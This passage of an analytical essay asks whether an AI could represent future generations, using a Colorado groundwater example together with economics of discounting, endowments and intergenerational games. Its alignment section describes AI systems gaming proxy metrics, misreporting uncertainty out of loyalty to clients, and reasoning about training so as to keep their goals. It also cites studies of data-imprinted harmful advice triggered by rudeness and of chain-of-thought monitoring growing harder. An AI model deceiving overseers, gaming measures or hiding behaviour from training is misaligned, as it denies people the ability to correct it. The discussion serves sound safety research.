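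But even if everyone knew that growth would be exactly 1.5%, someone with a δ of zero and an η of 1 would count the loss as about $226,000, while someone with Nordhaus's ethical values would count it as about $12,000. More information about 2126 could not show which of them was right. Using market interest rates would not avoid the problem, because weighing future people's losses at the rate at which living people save and borrow is also a moral choice. The commissioners could ask an AI for a single charge on each acre-foot, but they would first have to give it δ and η or accept the values its developers had chosen.

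## What would the AI bid with?

In the groundwater example, an AI representative could save 10 acre-feet by outbidding the golf course at $1,100 an acre-foot. Its discount rate determines whether it would bid. It would also need $11,000, which the household of 2126 cannot provide. Economists call the property or purchasing power that a party brings to a market its endowment. Somebody alive today would have to provide the AI's endowment, and its size would affect the price of water and who gets it.

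### Who owns the water

Suppose a present and a future generation share 100 units of water and 100 units of other goods, such as food, houses and machines. Each generation holds 50 units of the other goods. The present generation spends 20% of its wealth on water and the future generation spends 50%, perhaps because its climate is drier. Assume for now that the two can trade, even though the future generation does not exist yet.

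If the present owns all the water, and p is the price of a unit of water measured in other goods, the present's wealth is 50 + 100p and the future's is 50. What the two spend on water must add up to the value of all the water:

0.2 × (50 + 100p) + 0.5 × 50 = 100p

The price is therefore about 0.44, so the future's 25 units of spending buy about 57 units of water. Dividing the water differently would change the price.

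| Who owns the water | Price of water | Water used, present / future | Other goods used, present / future |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present | 0.44 | 43 / 57 | 75 / 25 |
| Half each | 0.54 | 29 / 71 | 62 / 38 |
| The future | 0.70 | 14 / 86 | 40 / 60 |

All three outcomes are efficient, because neither generation could gain without the other losing. If the present generation owned everything, including the other goods, the future generation would get nothing, and that would be efficient too.

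The price rises down the table because wealth moves to the generation that spends a larger share of its wealth on water. If both generations spent 35%, the price would be 0.54 whoever owned the water. But the future generation would still get 50 units if it owned half the water and only 32.5 if it owned none.

In *Intergenerational resource rights, efficiency, and social optimality*, Howarth and Norgaard (1990) complained that economists often call a way of using up a resource "optimal" when they have shown only that it is efficient. In their model of two generations over three periods, each division of resource rights between the generations leads to a different efficient outcome, and which outcome is best depends on how society weighs the generations' welfare.

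*Sustainability as Intergenerational Equity* (Norgaard, 1991) gives figures from a similar model with labor, capital and an exhaustible resource. If the first generation transfers no income to the second, the first's welfare is 1.73 and the second's is 0.19. Only about 3% of the resource remains for the last period, and its price nearly triples. A transfer of 1.5, about 65% of the second generation's consumption, makes their welfare almost equal, at 1.10 and 1.13. About 13% of the resource then remains for the last period, and its price less than doubles.

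In another of Norgaard's models, 20 overlapping generations live off capital and a resource that grows back, like trees. When older people give the next generation's welfare half the weight of their own, consumption falls by about 80% over 16 periods. At three quarters, consumption holds steady, and at full weight it grows more than sixfold. All three paths are also efficient.

Norgaard points out that the interest rate also depends on how income from these rights is divided between generations. Today's market rate already reflects how little future people own, so an AI cannot use it as a neutral guide to how much they should have.

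A market maker has the same problem, even though it needs no money of its own. If it calculates a charge for groundwater from today's prices, it takes today's ownership for granted. Norgaard gives the example of valuing wildlife by what tourists pay to fly to Costa Rica or East Africa. If future people had enforceable rights to that wildlife, protecting it might require such deep cuts in greenhouse gases that few tourists could fly there. Current travel spending would then be a poor guide to the wildlife's value.

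### How the future could pay

In the first row of the table, the future gives the present 25 units of other goods in exchange for water. People in 2126 cannot send anything back to us, but Broome and Foley (2016), in *A World Climate Bank*, use a story about two islands to explain how the trade could still work. Smog from Windward Island drifts to Leeward Island. The wind is so strong that the Leeward Islanders cannot send payment for cleaner air. But if the Windward Islanders regularly float gifts downwind, they can reduce their smog and keep some of the gifts as compensation.

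People today leave future generations roads, cities and machines as well as pollution. They could pump less groundwater, build somewhat less for the future, and consume what they save by building less. Future generations would then compensate them through a smaller inheritance. In the example, the future's 50 units of other goods would be what people today had planned to leave behind, and people today would keep 25 of them.

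Public debt can bring this about. A government could sell bonds and use the money to pay landowners not to pump. Savers who bought the bonds would have less to invest in factories and offices, interest rates would rise, and the least profitable projects would not go ahead. The residents of 2126 would inherit more water and fewer buildings. Broome and Foley stress that this is not literally borrowing from the future, since future taxpayers will repay future bondholders. Even if present people chose to leave nothing to their heirs, pensions could have a similar effect. A middle generation could pay more to the old now and collect more from the young later.

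Broome and Foley want a World Climate Bank to do this for greenhouse gases. It would sell bonds with terms of up to 300 years, whereas "long-term" in existing bond markets means about 50. The money would pay for the shift away from fossil fuels and compensate people who lose by it, including owners of coal and oil. Carbon taxes would cover the interest, with a share of national tax revenue added as carbon tax revenue shrinks. To stop countries from leaving, Broome and Foley would make membership a condition of belonging to bodies such as the World Trade Organization. The bank would also need an estimate of how much less capital later people would accept in return for a better climate, and an AI representative could provide it.

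The bank would help future people, but it treats the present generation as if it owned the atmosphere, much as in the first row of the table. Broome and Foley admit this, and compare it to paying someone to stop harming you, which leaves you better off without making the harm just. They also accept that the best outcome would require the present generation to make a sacrifice, and they propose the bank only because governments have refused to make one. In *A World Climate Bank*, a published reply, Arrhenius thinks they give up too early. Major reforms such as universal suffrage did not need everyone's agreement, and a government that can threaten fossil fuel companies with new laws can buy them out more cheaply.

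Arrhenius also objects that economists define efficiency for a fixed set of people, while climate policy changes which people will exist and how many. Broome and Foley therefore adopted a new definition that requires the resources left to future people to be at least as good as before. But they do not say whether to count resources in total or per person. If total resources grow by 10% and the population by 50%, each person gets 27% less. Broome (2024), in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, concedes that the new definition makes the usual lessons about efficiency less significant in practice.

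### Handing out endowments and letting people trade

A planner who preferred the second row of the table could reach that outcome without rationing water. The planner could either give the future half the water and let the two generations trade, or leave all the water with the present and transfer about 27 units of other goods to the future. The outcome would be the same because half the water is worth about 27 units at a price of 0.54.

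The second welfare theorem generalizes this. Under certain conditions, a market can reach any efficient outcome if a government first redistributes endowments in the right way. Economists therefore often treat fairness and efficiency as separate problems, using redistribution for fairness and prices for efficiency.

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, asks what the theorem requires in an economy where some AI systems are too capable for institutions to check and respond to reliably. The paper lists seven conditions, here in plain terms:

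1. Prices can support the chosen outcome, which may fail if, for example, half measures are useless.
2. A stable rule determines whose welfare counts.
3. The law directly protects any right that money cannot replace.
4. If an AI's preferences change with context, a stable rule determines which ones count.
5. Nobody can manipulate people's preferences between the redistribution and the trading in a way that upsets the outcome.
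6. Rules or prices cover AI systems that copy or rewrite themselves, if this would affect the outcome.
7. Institutions can verify that they got the outcome they intended.

Perrier argues that the usual proof needs all seven conditions, though some other method might work without them. The paper does not discuss future generations, but several of the conditions are especially hard to meet for them. Redistribution toward the future changes who is born, so the second condition needs a rule such as "whoever lives in the county in 2126", which still doesn't settle how many people that will be. The fifth is hard to meet because a century of schooling and advertising would come between the redistribution and some of the choices it was meant to serve. The seventh is hard to meet because nobody can ask the residents of 2126 whether the AI bought what they wanted.

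An endowment could still help future people if these conditions fail, but the county could not rely on it alone. The county might also need fixed limits, such as the 300-year rule, for things that money cannot replace.

### Where the endowment could come from

The most direct way to fund the AI's bids is to give it a share of the resource itself. A legislature could assign the AI half of the 3,000 acre-feet under the 100 acres, much as Howard's bargaining model assigns the resource to the second generation. This would cost taxpayers nothing unless they compensated the landowner, who would lose 1,500 acre-feet.

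The AI could instead draw on a public fund. Norway's government invests its oil and gas revenue abroad and aims to spend, over time, only the fund's expected real return, so that later Norwegians share in the wealth. An AI could manage part of such a fund, or spend part of it on things that future people will need. But if the money was already meant for them, spending it would make them richer overall only if the AI used it better than the fund would have.

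A tax on pumping, like Dennis's tax on using up resources, would raise money and discourage pumping. But such a tax raises less as it succeeds, which is why Broome and Foley also want national tax revenue behind their bank. A legislature could also repeal the tax at any time.

Finally, a donor could place land or water rights in a trust, an arrangement in which one party manages property for others, who can include people not yet born. Funding a trust through donations requires taking nothing from unwilling owners, but the trust will hold only as much as people choose to give. Legislators could also use a trust to hold property from the other sources.

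The form of the endowment matters more in practice than in the simple example. Suppose that after the redistribution, the present unexpectedly starts to spend 40% of its wealth on water instead of 20%. A future that owns half the water gets about 56 units, while one that received the 27 units of other goods instead gets only about 48, because water has become more expensive. But if recycling became so cheap that nobody wanted groundwater, the water rights would lose their value and the other goods would not.

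Giving the AI water would not guarantee that it kept the water. If it expected an acre-foot to be worth $1,000 to the household of 2126, it could sell 10 acre-feet to the golf course today for $10,000. At 3% interest, that would grow to about $192,000 in a century, when the water would be worth only $10,000. An AI that cared only about the household's wealth would therefore sell if it expected the money to be left alone, and the aquifer would be no fuller than if the AI had never been given the water.

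A much larger transfer could have a different effect. In Norgaard's models, when a whole generation transfers income to the next, saving and interest rates change, and more of the resource remains for later. One county's AI would transfer too little to change interest rates. To be sure of keeping the water, the county could put it in a trust that forbids the sale, but the household would then give up the chance of the $192,000.

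Living people could also undo some of the redistribution. Parents who knew that an AI was providing for their descendants might leave them less.

### Star systems for the unborn

Ownership matters most for resources that nobody owns yet. MacAskill (2025) writes in *Better Futures* that almost all the resources anyone can ever use lie outside our solar system. He asks whether people should divide them equally and, if so, what share should go to future generations. He says he has no good answers, but he thinks it reasonably likely that whoever reaches the resources first will keep them indefinitely, which he calls "seizers keepers".

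Dennis uses an example about castaways to explain what seems unfair about this. Roberta washes up on an island two days before the others and fences off a quarter of it. Future people are like the castaways who arrive after her.

Goldstein and Salib oppose dividing resources equally among all persons. When many people own small pieces of a resource, anyone who wants to use it has to make many deals, and a single owner can hold out for more money. They think medium-sized holdings usually work best, even if the first arrivals get them. Trade would then move resources to those who value them most. As evidence that early advantages fade, they note that neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today.

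Fragmentation is a good argument against giving each unborn person a separate piece of a star system, but a much weaker one against a single AI that holds a share for all of them. Dennis has a similar solution for land, in which a government would collect the rent and divide it equally, because it would be inefficient for everyone to rent out a separate plot. But a single holder might charge monopoly prices, and Goldstein and Salib also warn that collective ownership weakens incentives to use resources well. The AI could avoid some of these problems by leasing its share in medium-sized blocks.

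The argument about trade is weaker. In the water example, the two generations trade freely, but the future generation still ends up with 57, 71 or 86 units depending on what it owned at the start. If future people start with no claim on a star system, trade gives them no way to buy one.

### Outbidding everyone alive

If the AI's endowment gave each future person as much wealth as each living person, which might seem fair, the AI would outbid living people for almost everything. At Schmidt and Barrett's figure of 10,000 future people for each person alive now, living people would hold about 0.01% of all wealth. In the water example, that would buy only about 0.004 of the 100 units of water and 0.016 of the 100 units of other goods.

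This would defeat its own purpose, because future people need ancestors who live long enough to have children. An AI acting for them would therefore leave us enough to survive and raise families, but perhaps not much more.

Sharing only natural resources, as Dennis proposes, would soften this result. Each generation would keep what it produces, so living people would keep their wages. But equal shares of the groundwater would still be tiny. If the same ratio held in El Paso County, everyone living there now would together be entitled to about 0.3 acre-feet of the 3,000 under the 100 acres.

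Many resources do not have to be divided in this way, because generations can use them in turn. A farm that feeds people today can feed people in 2126 if its owners look after the soil. Under Dennis's rule that each generation must pass on an equally useful inheritance, the AI's budget would depend on how much damage the present generation does. People who farmed carefully would owe little, while those who pumped groundwater would owe later people a substitute, such as a water recycling plant.

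A budget based on the number of future people would also create a bad incentive. Whoever ran the AI could increase its budget by forecasting a larger population or by supporting policies that led to one. In the earlier example, depletion leads to 12 billion people and conservation to 8 billion, so an AI given a fixed amount per person would have 50% more to spend if it backed depletion.

The county could instead choose the result it wanted and work backward to the budget. Norgaard treats sustainability as a minimum standard of fairness between generations. In the first of his models, it takes a transfer of about 1.5 to keep the second generation's welfare from falling below the first's. The AI would then have enough to protect later people without a claim to most of the world's wealth. The right amount would depend on forecasts of growth. If the residents of 2126 will be richer than we are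 anyway, they may need no transfer of general wealth, though they could still need rights to water or a stable climate, which money could not replace.

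## What kind of alignment would the task require?

An AI representative would help future people only if it used its endowment for them, however large that endowment was. The older term "friendly AI", meaning an AI with good goals, leaves open whom the AI is friendly to. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) hoped that people could make machines far more intelligent than themselves "friendly to our concerns". "Our" might refer to the AI's owner, everyone alive, or everyone who will ever live. They mainly feared an AI that would take the resources people depend on and use them for some goal of its own, such as solving a mathematical problem. That AI would be unfriendly to everyone, so it hardly mattered whom "our" included. But it matters a great deal in deciding how fast to pump groundwater, because the interests of present and future people can conflict.

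Suppose the owner of the 100 acres in the Denver Basin has an AI agent that follows instructions perfectly. It finds the cheapest driller, sells when prices are high, and makes sure the owner pumps the full 30 acre-feet the state allows each year. The agent is honest and obeys the law, but it empties the aquifer faster than a less capable agent would. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) gives a similar example with self-driving cars. Passengers usually want to arrive sooner, while nearly everyone else is better off if the car saves energy. One study Baum cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed the car. A car that learned its driving style from its passengers would not account for anyone else's interests, including those of people not yet born.

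In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) call a very powerful AI aligned when its goals are compatible with the long-run flourishing of humankind. The landowner's agent may not meet this definition, even though it is aligned in the usual sense.

### Five conditions

An AI representative would have to meet five conditions. First, it must serve future people directly, not just living people who care about them. Otherwise it would stop representing a household in 2126 as soon as its living clients lost interest.

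The AI's goal must also be specified well enough that it still leads to good policies when the AI searches hard for ways to achieve it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks something well tends to stop doing so once people aim at the measure itself. Growiec and Prettner argue that humanity does not know exactly what it values, so it pursues imperfect substitutes such as GDP per person or reported life satisfaction. El Paso County might tell its AI to keep the water in its monitoring wells as high as possible. Suppose that one policy in 1,000 would raise the readings without saving any water, for example by moving all the pumping far away from the monitoring wells, and that such policies score better than those that do save water. An official who compared 10 policies would have about a 1% chance of finding one. An AI that compared 10,000 would almost certainly find one and choose it.

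The AI must keep its goal when circumstances change. Growiec and Prettner warn that an AI's final goals may differ from those its developers specified in training, and may be unstable. An AI trained on today's water disputes could learn to protect later residents, or it could learn to oppose pumping. Both goals would lead to the same decisions as long as pumping harmed later residents, so nobody could tell which one the AI had learned. If recycling then became so cheap that groundwater no longer mattered, an AI that had learned to oppose pumping would still block new homes, with no benefit to later residents.

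The AI must report its uncertainty honestly, which may conflict with loyalty to the people it represents. In the earlier example about waiting 20 years, keeping the water was the better choice only if the chance of cheap recycling was below about 79%. The household of 2126 loses nothing by waiting, whatever the chance is, so an AI loyal to it would have a reason to report a 60% chance when its estimate was 90%. Courts can let a lawyer argue one side because another lawyer argues the other, but the commissioners might have to wait decades to find out that the AI had misled them.

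Finally, the AI must accept correction by living people, even though their interests may conflict with those of the future people it represents. Suppose it advises on 100 projects, and the commissioners overturn 90% of its mistakes but also 30% of its sound judgments, because they find them inconvenient. If the AI is wrong in 40 cases, correction reduces the number of wrong decisions from 40 to 22. If it is wrong in only 10, correction raises the number from 10 to 28. At these rates, correction reduces the number of wrong decisions only if the AI is wrong more than a quarter of the time, and nobody today can measure how often it is wrong about 2126. But some mistakes do much more harm than others. When the commissioners ignore a sound objection, future people lose some water. An AI with a hidden fault and the authority to set charges for every well could do far more damage, which is a good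 reason to insist on correction even if the AI is usually right.

### The client who cannot complain

Most people who hire an agent soon find out how well it works. A household whose AI buys too little water in July runs short that month and complains, and the developer can fix the fault for all its other customers.

The AI would act on behalf of people who do not yet exist and who, as Schmidt and Barrett point out, cannot advocate for themselves as most other groups can. Baum compares them with animals. Researchers cannot survey a cow, but they can watch what it does or scan its brain, and they can do none of this with the residents of 2126. If the AI this year misjudges what future people need, they cannot complain, and it may repeat the error every year for a century.

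The absence of future people also affects training. Developers commonly train a language model by having people, or another model, score its answers, then adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more likely. A living customer can score answers to questions that concern them, but when a question concerns 2126, living raters can score only how good an answer seems to them. Suppose they care half as much about a future household's water as that household will. An AI that learned to satisfy them perfectly would undervalue the water by half. Hiring more raters would cancel out individual quirks, but not a bias that living people share. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment methods tend to combine many people's values, often implicitly. The bias could therefore enter without anybody choosing it.

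Models in training also reason about what their trainers reward, and they can get it wrong. OpenAI gives the example of a model in a test that rewards refusing dangerous instructions. The model may correctly recognize that its alignment is being tested, yet wrongly conclude that it should always obey. A living customer would soon notice such a mistake in an agent. But an AI representing future generations might wrongly conclude that its trainers wanted it to make only modest demands on the present, and nothing would reveal the mistake for decades.

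The county could reduce this problem by starting with people who will be born soon. If an AI spoke in 2026 for people born in the 2030s, the oldest of them could judge its work by about 2050, and developers could use their judgments to correct its successors. They would not be neutral judges, since the AI's advice would have helped shape the county they grew up in. They also could not say how well it had served the people of 2126.

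### What we would want if we knew more

An AI could try to work out what people would think if they learned and reflected more, instead of learning what raters think now. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed this for humanity as a whole. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. In one sense, Fred wants box B. The proposed AI would apply this idea to much harder questions. It would estimate what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and it would act where these wishes agreed.

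Yudkowsky names three things that should make the AI cautious: spread (unpredictability in what someone would want), muddle (self-contradiction), and distance (how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today). All three should weaken the case for steering toward a particular outcome more than the case for preventing one. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should visibly stop instead of guessing. For the aquifer, this caution would favor leaving the water in the ground while opinion was unsettled. But Yudkowsky revised the idea as he wrote, and came to treat some of these rules as ones people might adopt later, not as part of the AI's starting design.

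Future people count only indirectly in this scheme. The AI would start from the wishes of the billions of people "now in existence" and look ahead for anything they would predictably regret. Yudkowsky cares about the trillions or more who may live later, but he thinks at least some of the key decisions rightfully belong to people alive now. He also concedes that if 80% of humanity wanted one thing and 20% another, the 80% might vote to disenfranchise the rest, and he would not build in a rule against it. Future people would be in a weaker position than that minority because they would start without a vote, so the majority could exclude them just by not giving them one.

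Extrapolating the wishes of living people might bring them closer to those of later people. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, who think the approach may be productive, imagine that the ancient Greeks had fixed their own values in the machines that would run the world. We would regard that as a tragedy, because the Greeks accepted slavery. Greeks who had known more and reflected longer might have rejected it, as we do. But later people may also differ from us for reasons unrelated to reflection. After long thought, the residents of 2026 might prefer open prairie to new houses, while the residents of 2126, having grown up in the houses, might prefer the houses. Extrapolation would then show what thoughtful people of today wanted for the residents of 2126, which is useful to an AI acting as their trustee but could mislead one acting as their delegate.

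Yudkowsky also considers a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. He sees that this is risky, because good changes can look terrible in advance, as the America of 2000 would have to many Americans of 1800. Nobody could adjust the outcome to taste, however: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." A similar rule could let the commissioners stop an AI representative but not rewrite its goal to suit landowners. Yudkowsky thinks that stopping the AI would leave humanity no worse off than before. But future people would lose their only representative, and the commissioners could threaten to stop the AI to make it ask for less.

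### Whose views count

Baum argues that designers cannot avoid moral choices by telling an AI to follow society's views, whether present or extrapolated. Society has no single view until someone decides whose views count (standing), how to find out what they are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). The designers have to make these decisions before the AI starts work, much as men had to decide whether women could vote.

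Baum thinks that unless designers include future generations from the outset, the AI will probably give their interests little weight. It might then help the present generation use up nonrenewable resources. Leaving out children may do less harm, because their parents have a say and tend to care about them, but people tend to care less about later generations. Some writers would leave future people out on principle. Baum quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who in 1963 considered it "axiomatic" that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members.

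Measurement may be harder still. The designers would have to choose a proxy to answer for future people. Even living people's views about the future depend on how researchers measure them. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount later gains and losses, which found annual rates from −6% to infinity. An acre-foot of water worth $1,000 to a household in 2126 would count as about $487,000 today at the lowest rate and as nothing at the highest.

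Extrapolation might narrow that range, but Baum warns that reflection can also make people's views worse. After careful thought, the philosopher David Benatar concluded that it is wrong to have children and that humanity should die out. An AI representative that adopted this view would try to prevent future generations from existing. Baum admits that nobody knows whether such cases are rare.

If an AI combines the views of a society, people could bias it by changing that society, for example through fertility policy, as Baum points out in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. This is a particular danger for an AI that represents future people, because almost any large policy changes who will be born.

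Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want collective decisions at every stage of an AI's development, from whether to build it to what goal to give it. They count everyone affected as a stakeholder and would let advocacy groups or regulators speak for the public. They also want a democratic process to decide how much weight each group gets. Such a process would be better than leaving the choice to a few engineers, but everyone who decided how much weight to give future people would be alive today.

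This might be good enough if living people cared sufficiently about posterity. Many do care, and nobody will build an AI representative unless they do. Their concern is a fair substitute where everyone's interests coincide, as in keeping poison out of the aquifer, but it is least reliable where interests conflict. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes such a conflict over AI itself. Superintelligent AI might soon lead to technology that stops aging, so people who want to save their own lives have a reason to hurry, while humanity's long-run potential depends on avoiding a disaster. If a ten-year delay would cut the chance of human extinction from 10% to 5%, but 7% of the people now alive would die in the meantime, the delay would lower a living person's chance of surviving to benefit from 90% to about 88%. Someone who cared only about people now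 alive would reject the delay, while anyone speaking for later generations would accept it.

An AI that represented only living people's concern for future generations would side with the living in cases like this. It would also add little to elections, where voters can already express that concern.

### How current models behave

Developers publish principles that describe how they want their models to behave. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, from the research group Forethought, quotes two of these documents. OpenAI's is meant to apply "0-3 months ahead of the present", and Anthropic's, written for its Claude models, "is likely to change in important ways in the future". Principles written for the next three months can still include an instruction to consider the next century. But an AI that served the household of 2126 would be revised many times, and any revision could reduce the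 weight it gave to that household. Forethought expects the behavior that developers aim for now to have a large influence on later, more powerful models. If so, it already matters whether developers ask models to consider future people, and mistakes may be hard to undo.

Training can also change a model's stance on future people by accident. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one character argued for either safeguarding future generations or helping people alive today, and another asked questions. Each advocate had something from a university, such as a Yale sweatshirt or a Wichita State cup. The researchers varied which side's advocates had items from elite universities, then asked the model open questions about moral priorities and had it choose between fictional charities.

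| Version of GPT-4.1 | Open answers that favored future people | Probability of choosing the future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the stories | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite advocates favor future generations | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite advocates favor people alive today | 21.1% | 44.8% |

Giving the elite universities to the defenders of future generations doubled the share of open answers that favored future people, compared with assigning universities at random, although a person's university has no bearing on the argument. The charity results are harder to explain. Even stories with universities assigned at random raised the probability from 16% to 69%, so most of that change was caused by something other than the link to elite universities. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and choices between invented charities are a weak guide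 to the advice it would give on groundwater. Even so, a county that bought an AI representative could not assume that the developers had intended the AI's concern for people in 2126, or its lack of concern.

Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* bears on whether an AI would keep its goal in new situations. In 100 of the 6,000 training stories, a helpful character gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After training on the stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. A county that tested such an AI only with polite questions would miss this behavior, which could then appear if someone was rude to the AI at a public meeting about water.

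Some models also consider how training will change them. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe routine tests for the safety organization Apollo Research in which a language model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions might shape later models. For instance, it considered that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely. It appeared to think its developers wanted the goals it was protecting. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals unchanged, and pursue them afterward. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about rewards. OpenAI reports similar reasoning in an internal model, including about how training might favor one forecast over another. Such reasoning would be a serious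 fault in an AI whose forecasts nobody could check for a century.

An AI representative might reason this way out of loyalty. If it cared about the household of 2126, it would have a reason to hide any behavior the commissioners might want to train out of it. The commissioners could not easily tell whether it was protecting its clients or a bad goal.

They could try to find out by monitoring what the AI does and the reasoning it writes down, but that is becoming harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability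 across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes, from two imperfect indicators, that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Living customers may notice an AI's failure that monitoring has missed, but an AI representing future generations would have no such customers, so monitoring would have to catch nearly everything.

### Would a trustworthy AI need the role?

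If developers solved these problems and built an AI that met all five conditions, it would seem odd to use it only to represent future generations. People could ask it to weigh everyone's interests, present and future, and then follow its advice, which would leave a separate representative with nobody to bargain with. Yudkowsky expected something like this from a friendly AI that worked. In a 2004 mailing-list post, he called such an AI "transparent" because running it would simply be a way for humanity to carry out its own extrapolated wishes.

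This objection overlooks that a trustworthy AI can work for anyone. Two honest, capable lawyers can represent opposite sides, and a person without a lawyer gains little if the other side's lawyer is honest. If every landowner in El Paso County had a perfectly faithful agent, as in the world Krier imagines, the household of 2126 would still need its own. The special role of representing future generations becomes unnecessary only if the AI's goal already covers everyone.

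An AI with such a goal would need far more trust than a representative would, because it would have to decide how much present people should give up for future ones, and people would have to accept its answer. Even experts on discounting disagree on that question. A representative that argues for one party can leave the decision to others. The less power a representative has, the less trust it needs, so a consultant needs much less than a market maker. UK AISI notes that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, so giving one a market maker's authority now would be reckless.

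The objection is strongest against the consultant, which needs the least trust. If the commissioners already had an AI that answered honestly when they asked how a pumping rule would affect people in 2126, a second AI could tell them little new. Its main use would be to raise the question when they would rather not ask. The county could get much of that benefit from a rule requiring them to ask, or from a human official with an ordinary AI.

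## What have experiments on decisions across generations shown?

No one will know until 2126 how well an AI representative served the people of El Paso County. The nearest evidence comes from games in which one group of people decides how much to leave for the next, and from studies in which an algorithm learns from people's choices or sets the rules they play by.

### A pool passed from group to group

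*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes an influential game of this kind. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 20. The pool refills for another five people if the group takes no more than 50 in total; otherwise, every later group gets nothing. After each group there is an 80% chance that another follows, so a game lasts five groups on average. Five groups that each take 50 units earn 250 in all, whereas a first group that takes all 100 leaves nothing for the rest. Each group still earns most by emptying the pool, since later groups cannot repay it for holding back.

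When players chose individually, 68% took a fair share of 10 units or fewer. But of the 18 pools that had a second group waiting, only 4 refilled, and none lasted until a fourth group. The researchers then started 20 new pools in which each player proposed an amount and all five had to take the median (middle) proposal. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended.

Arithmetic explains most of the difference. Suppose fair players take 10 units each and selfish ones take 20. When people choose individually, one selfish player raises the total to 60, so the pool survives only if all five are fair. If each player has a 68% chance of being fair, that happens 0.68^5, or about 15%, of the time. Under the vote, three fair players are enough to make the median 10, and there is an 81% chance of having at least three. The vote also led more people to choose fairly, with 88% proposing a fair share. Hauser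 and colleagues think some people want to conserve but see no point if others will empty the pool anyway.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what an AI participant could add. If an AI filled one of the five places and took nothing, like the fifth bidder that leaves its water in the ground, the group could tolerate one selfish player but not two.

| How the group decides | Chance the pool survives one group | Chance it survives five groups |
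|---|---|---|
| Five people choose individually | 15% | Under 0.1% |
| Four people choose individually, and an AI takes nothing | 62% | 9% |
| Five people vote, and 68% are fair | 81% | 35% |
| Five people vote, and 88% are fair | 99% | 93% |

The AI would help a good deal in any one generation, but a resource has to survive every generation. The calculation also overstates the AI's effect, because no player in the game can take more than 20 units to offset what the AI saves. In the Denver Basin, other landowners could take more to offset those savings.

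Voting rarely saved the pool unless it bound everyone. In another version, three players voted and had to follow the result, while the other two took what they liked. If those two took 20 units each, the voters could save the pool only by taking about 3 each. Hauser and colleagues simulated 10,000 pools by randomly sampling the players' actual decisions. After 15 groups, 84% of the pools survived under full voting but only 1.5% under partial voting. El Paso County's 300-year rule for new housing has a similar weakness, since it does not bind landowners in neighboring counties.

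Voting also protects the pool only if a majority cares about later generations. In an ordinary shared-resource game, even selfish people vote for restraint because they will benefit from it themselves, but in this game the benefit goes to later players, so a selfish majority would vote to empty the pool. The players did care enough, but restraint cost them little because the most anyone could earn from the game was $1. Hauser and colleagues cite evidence that people behave much the same in other games with stakes about ten times higher. The golf course would still give up far more than that by going without 10 acre-feet of water that it values at $10,000. Each cut of ten percentage points in the amount a group could safely take reduced a pool's chance of survival by about 15 points. The Denver Basin is a harder case still because it barely refills, however little people take.

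### What an algorithm learns from its trainers

If most people care somewhat about future generations, an AI might learn that concern from their behavior. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) tested whether people set a better example when they know an algorithm is learning from them.

Researchers paired up students in Frankfurt and made one of each pair the "dictator", economists' term for a player who alone decides how to divide money. The dictator made 30 choices between two ways of splitting points, which the researchers later exchanged for euros. An algorithm then used those choices to predict what the dictator would do in a 31st case, and the pair received whatever it predicted. All 161 dictators knew this from the start. The researchers varied whether the algorithm would also affect a later pair of participants,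 and whether the dictator could suffer from the algorithm's decisions.

| What the dictator knew | Selfish choices when the two players' interests conflicted |
|---|---|
| The algorithm will decide only for this pair | 66% |
| It will also use these choices when it decides for a later pair | 68% |
| In addition, the dictator will get half of what the later dictator gets | 73% |
| As above, but with a 50% chance of getting half of what the later receiver gets instead | 48% |
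| The algorithm will decide only for this pair, but the two payments may be swapped | 58% |

Neither knowing about the later pair nor receiving a share of the later dictator's earnings made a detectable difference, though with about 30 dictators in each version, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Selfish choices fell sharply when dictators might end up with the later receiver's share. Self-interest explains only part of this drop, because across all 30 choices in that version, someone who cared only about money would have chosen the selfish option 80% of the time, but the dictators chose it 59% of the time.

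Whether the later pair itself mattered is less certain. The drop from 58% to 48% suggests that dictators were fairer when the risk of swapping places came with consequences for other people. But the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many comparisons they made.

This is a problem for an AI meant to learn concern for the future from present behavior. No landowner alive today will be in the position of the household of 2126, so today's landowners don't face the risk that made dictators fairer. Telling them that their pumping records will train an AI representative would probably not make them pump less. The algorithm's accuracy was not the problem, since it predicted about 82% of the choices held back to test it.

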